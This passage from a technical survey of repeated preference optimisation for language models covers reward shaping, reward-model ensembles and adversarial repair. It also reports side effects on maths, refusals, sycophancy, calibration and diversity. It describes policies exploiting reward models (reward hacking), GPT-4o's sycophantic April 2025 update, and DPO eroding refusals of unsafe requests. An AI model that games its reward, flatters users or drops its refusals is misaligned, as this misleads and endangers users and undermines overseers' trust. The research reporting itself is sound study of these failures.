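Another approach limits how much the policy can gain from a very high score. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through the logistic function:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

A lead of 1 point over the reference gives a reward of 0.73, 4 points gives 0.98, and 8 points gives just under 1. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to beat the reference but almost none to extend an already large lead. Bounded rewards also make PPO's critic easier to train.

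After one pass of PPO on Gemma 2 2B, DeepSeek-V3 judged each model's AlpacaEval 2 answers against those of the supervised starting model:

| Treatment of the reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| From one reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
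| Logistic, as above | 70.8% |

The near-zero win rates show how badly PPO can fail, but they were measured at the end of training. Fu and colleagues found that shaping had only a limited effect on peak performance, so choosing the best checkpoint from each run would narrow the differences considerably. Shaping mainly lengthens the period when the policy is good. The reward curve levels off during that period, which gives a practical signal to stop. In a small check with another dataset, two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and preferred the policy's response to the reference about 70% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

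This kind of shaping cannot improve the labels for DPO. The logistic function never changes the order of two scores, so the chosen and rejected responses stay the same. In the second section's three-response example, the flawed response would still have ranked highest.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble can change the labels, because a response that one reward model scores too highly may not be scored too highly by the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance as ways to combine the five scores.

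Suppose four of five reward models give a flawed response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 4, while all five give a sound response 1.3. The flawed response has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.3. The sound response ranks higher if we instead use the lowest score (1.3 to 1) or subtract half the variance from the average (1.3 to 0.88).

The researchers ran a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-*n*, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, or about 30% without flipped labels. With PPO, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty of 0.2, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced the gain.

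Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. This is a serious limitation for models that differ only in their random seed, because they share a pretrained base and a dataset. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold scores on the starting policy's responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on responses designed to exploit a reward model (−0.70). Penalising disagreement may therefore just add noise until the policy has moved well away from its starting point.

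### Training reward models on their own failures

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to find a reward model's faults. They trained a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. This exposed weaknesses in leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did the same for answers without punctuation. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the sampled failures.

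The Skywork and 340B models are among the labellers that brought no gain in the Chatbot Arena vote described in the seventh section. These faults may not be the reason, since an instruct model rarely writes such answers.

The researchers repaired reward models they had trained themselves by adding about 1,000 pairs in which an exploitative response loses to a normal one, then retraining the reward models from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could then train for two to three times as many updates and still outperform its starting point. Its best result improved only slightly, and the procedure took three times as much compute.

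Tamber and colleagues used cheaper attacks, such as swapping words or inserting unrelated sentences, and trained the reward model not to give the altered text a higher score. They then used ordinary and adversarially trained reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash compared the results with the original model on prompts from WildBench and a newer version of Arena-Hard:

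| Reward model | KL penalty | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 37.4% |

Adversarial training helped slightly. Its policies beat those from the ordinary reward model in 52% to 53% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and drifted less from the original model. A more heavily trained version of the reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies, so accuracy on existing comparisons is not a sufficient test of a reward model. These results do not include human judgments of the outputs.

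### Which remedies suit a further pass?

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy, but people usually use a public reward model to avoid paying for them. As a partial substitute, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model during training, so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

For an offline DPO pass, ensembles and adversarially trained reward models can improve the labels, while early stopping and a stronger penalty limit the damage from remaining errors. For online training, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on drift with reward shaping, because weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can still fail under very strong optimisation. Most of these remedies mainly delay or reduce the decline, and none has been shown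 to raise the best achievable result by much for an already tuned model.

### A deployed case: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a related failure with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

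The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

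OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

The case differs from training on a reward model's labels alone because the extra signal came from real users and OpenAI combined it with other rewards. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the user ratings, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update may not have been a further pass in the sense used here, because OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained model.

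The error also differed from the one in the simulations, where the gold labels are correct by definition and the proxy fails to reproduce them. Here, a thumbs-up could accurately record what a user liked at that moment and still be a poor guide to what would help that user. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have had the same fault.

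## What do the models lose?

A model can lose much of its ability in mathematics during a further round of preference optimisation, even as its chat scores rise. The loss depends on the starting model and the learning rate, and a gentler round can keep most of the chat gain with almost no measured loss. There is less evidence on other losses because most studies of refusals, sycophancy and calibration start from models with no earlier preference training.

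### Mathematics and knowledge

Besides the chat benchmarks, Meng and colleagues gave their further-tuned models six tests with known answers. These include GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of all six |
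|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 68.7 | 67.1 | 51.7 | 66.9 |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 49.8 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 50.7 | 65.6 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 54.5 | 67.3 | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| SimPO, ArmoRM labels | 55.7 | 66.5 | 63.9 | 67.7 |

The GSM8K score fell by 13 to 19 points, but the average barely reflects this. Training with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels even raised the average above the released model's, because large gains on TruthfulQA and a school science test outweighed the loss in maths.

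After users complained about the released SimPO models, Meng and colleagues repeated the training at lower learning rates. They tested the retrained models with no worked examples in the prompt, whereas the GSM8K and MMLU scores above came from prompts with five worked examples.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K, no examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
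| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, about two-thirds of the largest gain, and lost 1.5 points in maths, which is within the sampling error for a test of about 1,300 questions. The next 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 came with a further loss of almost 20 points in maths. A researcher who chose the learning rate by AlpacaEval 2 score alone would pick the one with the large maths loss.

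The model trained at the highest rate lost 6.8 points on MMLU without examples in the prompt but only 0.6 with them, so its knowledge seems mostly intact. It may have become worse at working through a question and giving the answer in the expected form when it has no examples to copy.

Gemma-2-9B-it, by contrast, did not lose accuracy on GSM8K. It scored 87.4% before the further pass, 88.5% after DPO, and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO at three learning rates, the highest of which was also 10⁻⁶. Its MMLU score fell by at most about one point. Mistral-7B-Instruct kept its GSM8K score of about 40% after DPO but lost 5 points after SimPO.

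### Why does mathematics suffer?

Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the training data, the training settings, a mismatch in chat templates (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), and the preference loss itself. The loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as the first section explains. This could be especially harmful in maths, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by one token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5".

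The learning rate is the best-supported explanation for the loss, since changing it alone nearly removed the loss. A template mismatch is a poor explanation because it should also have hurt the models trained at lower rates. The choice of prompts cannot explain the loss alone, because Gemma trained on the same prompts with the same labeller without the same loss. Better labels may help a little, since Llama 3 kept about 5 points more on GSM8K with ArmoRM's labels than with PairRM's under both DPO and SimPO.

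*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) associates weaker reasoning with the drift that can occur in training without a reference model. But Llama 3's maths performance fell as much under DPO, which uses a reference model, as under SimPO. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 remains unexplained, though Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two released checkpoints.

Preference training does not have to harm reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained models on pairs of reasoning traces and found that performance on unfamiliar reasoning tasks rose steadily as the gap in ability between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected traces widened. In a further round of training on a model's own chat answers, there is no such gap because the same model writes both answers, and a general reward model may often fail to give the better-reasoned answer the higher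 score.

### Adding a supervised loss

The SimPO study tested four loss functions that include a supervised term on the chosen response. With ArmoRM labels, three of them kept Llama 3's GSM8K score within 2 points of the original, while the fourth, RRHF, lowered it by 10 points. Adding the term to SimPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, as the fifth section describes.

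The supervised term may work partly by weakening the whole pass. KTO has no such term, yet it also kept most of the maths score (66.4%) and gained as little on AlpacaEval 2 as the losses that have one. Lowering the learning rate looks like a better trade-off. With the supervised term, SimPO's drop in maths was still 36% of its original size, and it scored 41.4% on AlpacaEval 2. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead, the drop was 7% of its original size and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 44.6%. The comparison is rough because the first maths figure comes from prompts with worked examples and the second from prompts without.

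Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding a supervised term to online DPO when training on maths problems. The chosen responses hardly lost probability in those runs, so there was little for the term to correct.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose a loss called MMPO. Over five passes through the data, it kept general ability better than DPO and SimPO did, on the average of ten benchmarks. They present it as a new form of preference optimisation, but the two terms in their published code simplify to

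$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big)-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=-s_w$$

where *s_w* and *s_l* are the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each plus an amount that training cannot change. The rejected response drops out, which leaves ordinary supervised training on the chosen one. The result is therefore further evidence that supervised training is gentle on other abilities. All their starting models had only supervised fine-tuning, and the chosen responses came from other models, so the result may not carry over to a further pass.

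Researchers can also adjust the balance after training. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) moved the weights of released instruct models partway back towards their pretrained versions, which made the models better at learning a task from examples in the prompt. With a 1% relative fall in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, the relative improvement in this ability was 5.9% for Llama 2 70B, 4.9% for Llama 3 70B and 1.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. After a further pass of preference optimisation, researchers could similarly mix the new weights with those of the original instruct model.

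### Training on chat and mathematics together

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how training on chat affects maths performance, and how training on maths affects chat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on chat prompts scored by Athene-RM-8B, on maths problems marked by an automatic checker, or on both. They tested maths on MATH500 and AMC23, which are sets of competition problems, and chat on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

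| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both in every batch | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

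Chat training lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12 points, while maths training slightly improved its chat scores. Chat training also erased all the gains from earlier maths training, but maths training after chat training restored the model's maths performance and left its chat scores higher than before.

Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch avoided the loss. The mixed run came within 1.5 points of the maths-only run on both maths tests and did at least as well as the chat-only run on both chat benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues think that maths rewards help on the chat benchmarks because some of those prompts involve maths or code. The extra chat gains could also come from more chat data, since the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000. Extra chat data cannot explain why the mixed run's maths scores held up, because maths scores fell in the run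 that ended with 100,000 chat prompts.

Models trained to reason may be less vulnerable. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) applied DPO to large reasoning models using general conversation data, and the models' scores on six maths benchmarks held steady or improved. Their earlier reasoning training may not have included preference tuning.

### High win rates from failing models

With a poor labeller, a model's win rate can rise even as the model stops working. Oh and colleagues used online DPO to train three small supervised models to give harmless answers. This was the models' first preference tuning, not a further round. Each cell gives the win rate over the starting model, as judged by the labeller used in training, followed by the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks. The figures are for randomly selected pairs.

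| Labeller | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model | 74%, −11.5 points | 98%, −5.3 points | 79%, −12.4 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 77%, +0.2 points | 61%, +1.2 points | 74%, +0.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 86%, +0.1 points | 85%, +0.5 points | 69%, +0.3 points |

The two largest falls are averages over three random seeds with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, so only some runs collapsed. In a run with a reward model built for safety, Gemma-2B gave only empty answers after 500 updates, yet its win rate was still above 70% because empty answers are harmless. The weak reward model did not always do damage, and when Oh and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B on helpfulness instead, benchmark accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

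### Refusals

A further pass can make a model comply with dangerous requests even when it is meant to teach refusal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from an instruct model and labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. When both or neither of the responses refused, they used the reward model PairRM to choose the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

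This happened because both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Suppose a model gives a polite refusal 50% of the time, a blunt refusal 45% and a harmful answer 5%. If the polite refusal is chosen and the blunt one rejected, training could reduce the polite refusal to 20% and the blunt one to 1%, while raising the harmful answer to 79%. The DPO loss would fall because the chosen response is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one, even though the model now usually gives the harmful answer.

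Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and show that it is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. They measure this with a score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

*H*(*y*) is the sum of the network's internal vectors at each token of response *y*. The score is high when the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses point the same way, in which case lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less.

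Displacement is a serious risk when safety training uses reward-model labels, because a reward model will score one refusal above another even when neither is better. It is less clear that training on ordinary chat data carries the same risk. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly address safety and that the UltraFeedback dataset mainly concerns helpfulness.

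Evidence from first rounds of preference optimisation suggests that training on chat preferences can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena reduced refusals of such prompts by an average of 9.1 points in one supervised model, and by 6.8 points in a version whose pretraining had ended with safety-related data.

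Training can also make a model refuse too often. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that using human-written refusals as chosen responses had this effect on a small supervised model and made it forget other skills. Refusals that the model wrote itself, prompted by a special instruction, did not cause these problems. Razin and colleagues had good results with refusals from other models, but they tested only unsafe prompts, which would not reveal excessive refusal.

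### Sycophancy

GPT-4o became much more flattering when OpenAI added an extra reward signal to its training, but the two most detailed studies of the training stages find that preference tuning does not always increase sycophancy. Both studies examine the first round of preference tuning after supervised fine-tuning, not a further round.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every stage of training with three sycophancy benchmarks. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference training, the supervised models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it.

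Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in one of the same model families. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. After DPO, the rate rose from 12% to 32% for OLMo-3-7B but fell slightly for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3 points in the same kind of behaviour for OLMo 3, but the benchmark they used had different questions and increasingly strong rebuttals.

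The increase in sycophancy depended on which models wrote the training responses. In half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in to users far less often. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on them with the chosen and rejected labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. The responses contained no obvious sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

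In a further pass on the policy's own samples, the same model writes both responses, which makes that ratio 1 and its logarithm zero. Sycophancy should therefore not arise in this way. A reward model that favours agreement could still introduce it by picking the more agreeable of two samples. For that case, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that keeps the trained policy as close as possible to the usual solution while preventing any increase in agreement with the user's stated view.

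### Truthfulness and confidence

Llama 3's scores on TruthfulQA rose by 5 to 12 points in the table above, which surprised Meng and colleagues. They suggest the preference data may include examples that emphasise truthfulness. The benchmark tests whether a model avoids well-known misconceptions, so a higher score does not mean the model invents fewer facts in a long answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B more indifferent to truth, though it is unclear whether those versions had been tuned on preferences before this RLHF.

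A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so they reward confident guessing.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO adds to the problem because its loss rewards a wide gap between two responses, regardless of whether the resulting probabilities match how often the model is right. If so, a second round should make the model even more overconfident. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be. A model with no preference optimisation flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work. After DPO, it flagged about 45%, although its accuracy had improved.

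One remedy for overconfidence is to calibrate either the reward model or the scores it gives during PPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests both methods and reports no loss of quality in open-ended answers.

### Diversity

Preference optimisation narrows the range of a model's answers even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose two answers are equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exact solution at β = 1 gives the first answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the first answer appears 98% of the time. A second identical round raises this to 99.97%, so the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer.

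*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that RLHF and DPO with a KL penalty fail to represent varied preferences, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a lower β reduces diversity further. Measurements also show a loss of diversity, at least after a first round of preference training. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which models gave less varied output after RLHF or DPO than their base models did.

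The closest measurement of what a further pass loses comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who tracked entropy while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It fell sharply during online training on maths problems and less during training on chat. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably keep it stable.

Some newer methods change the pairs or the loss instead. One favours chosen responses that differ from the model's usual ones, and another allows tie labels, so that training does not suppress one of two equally good answers.
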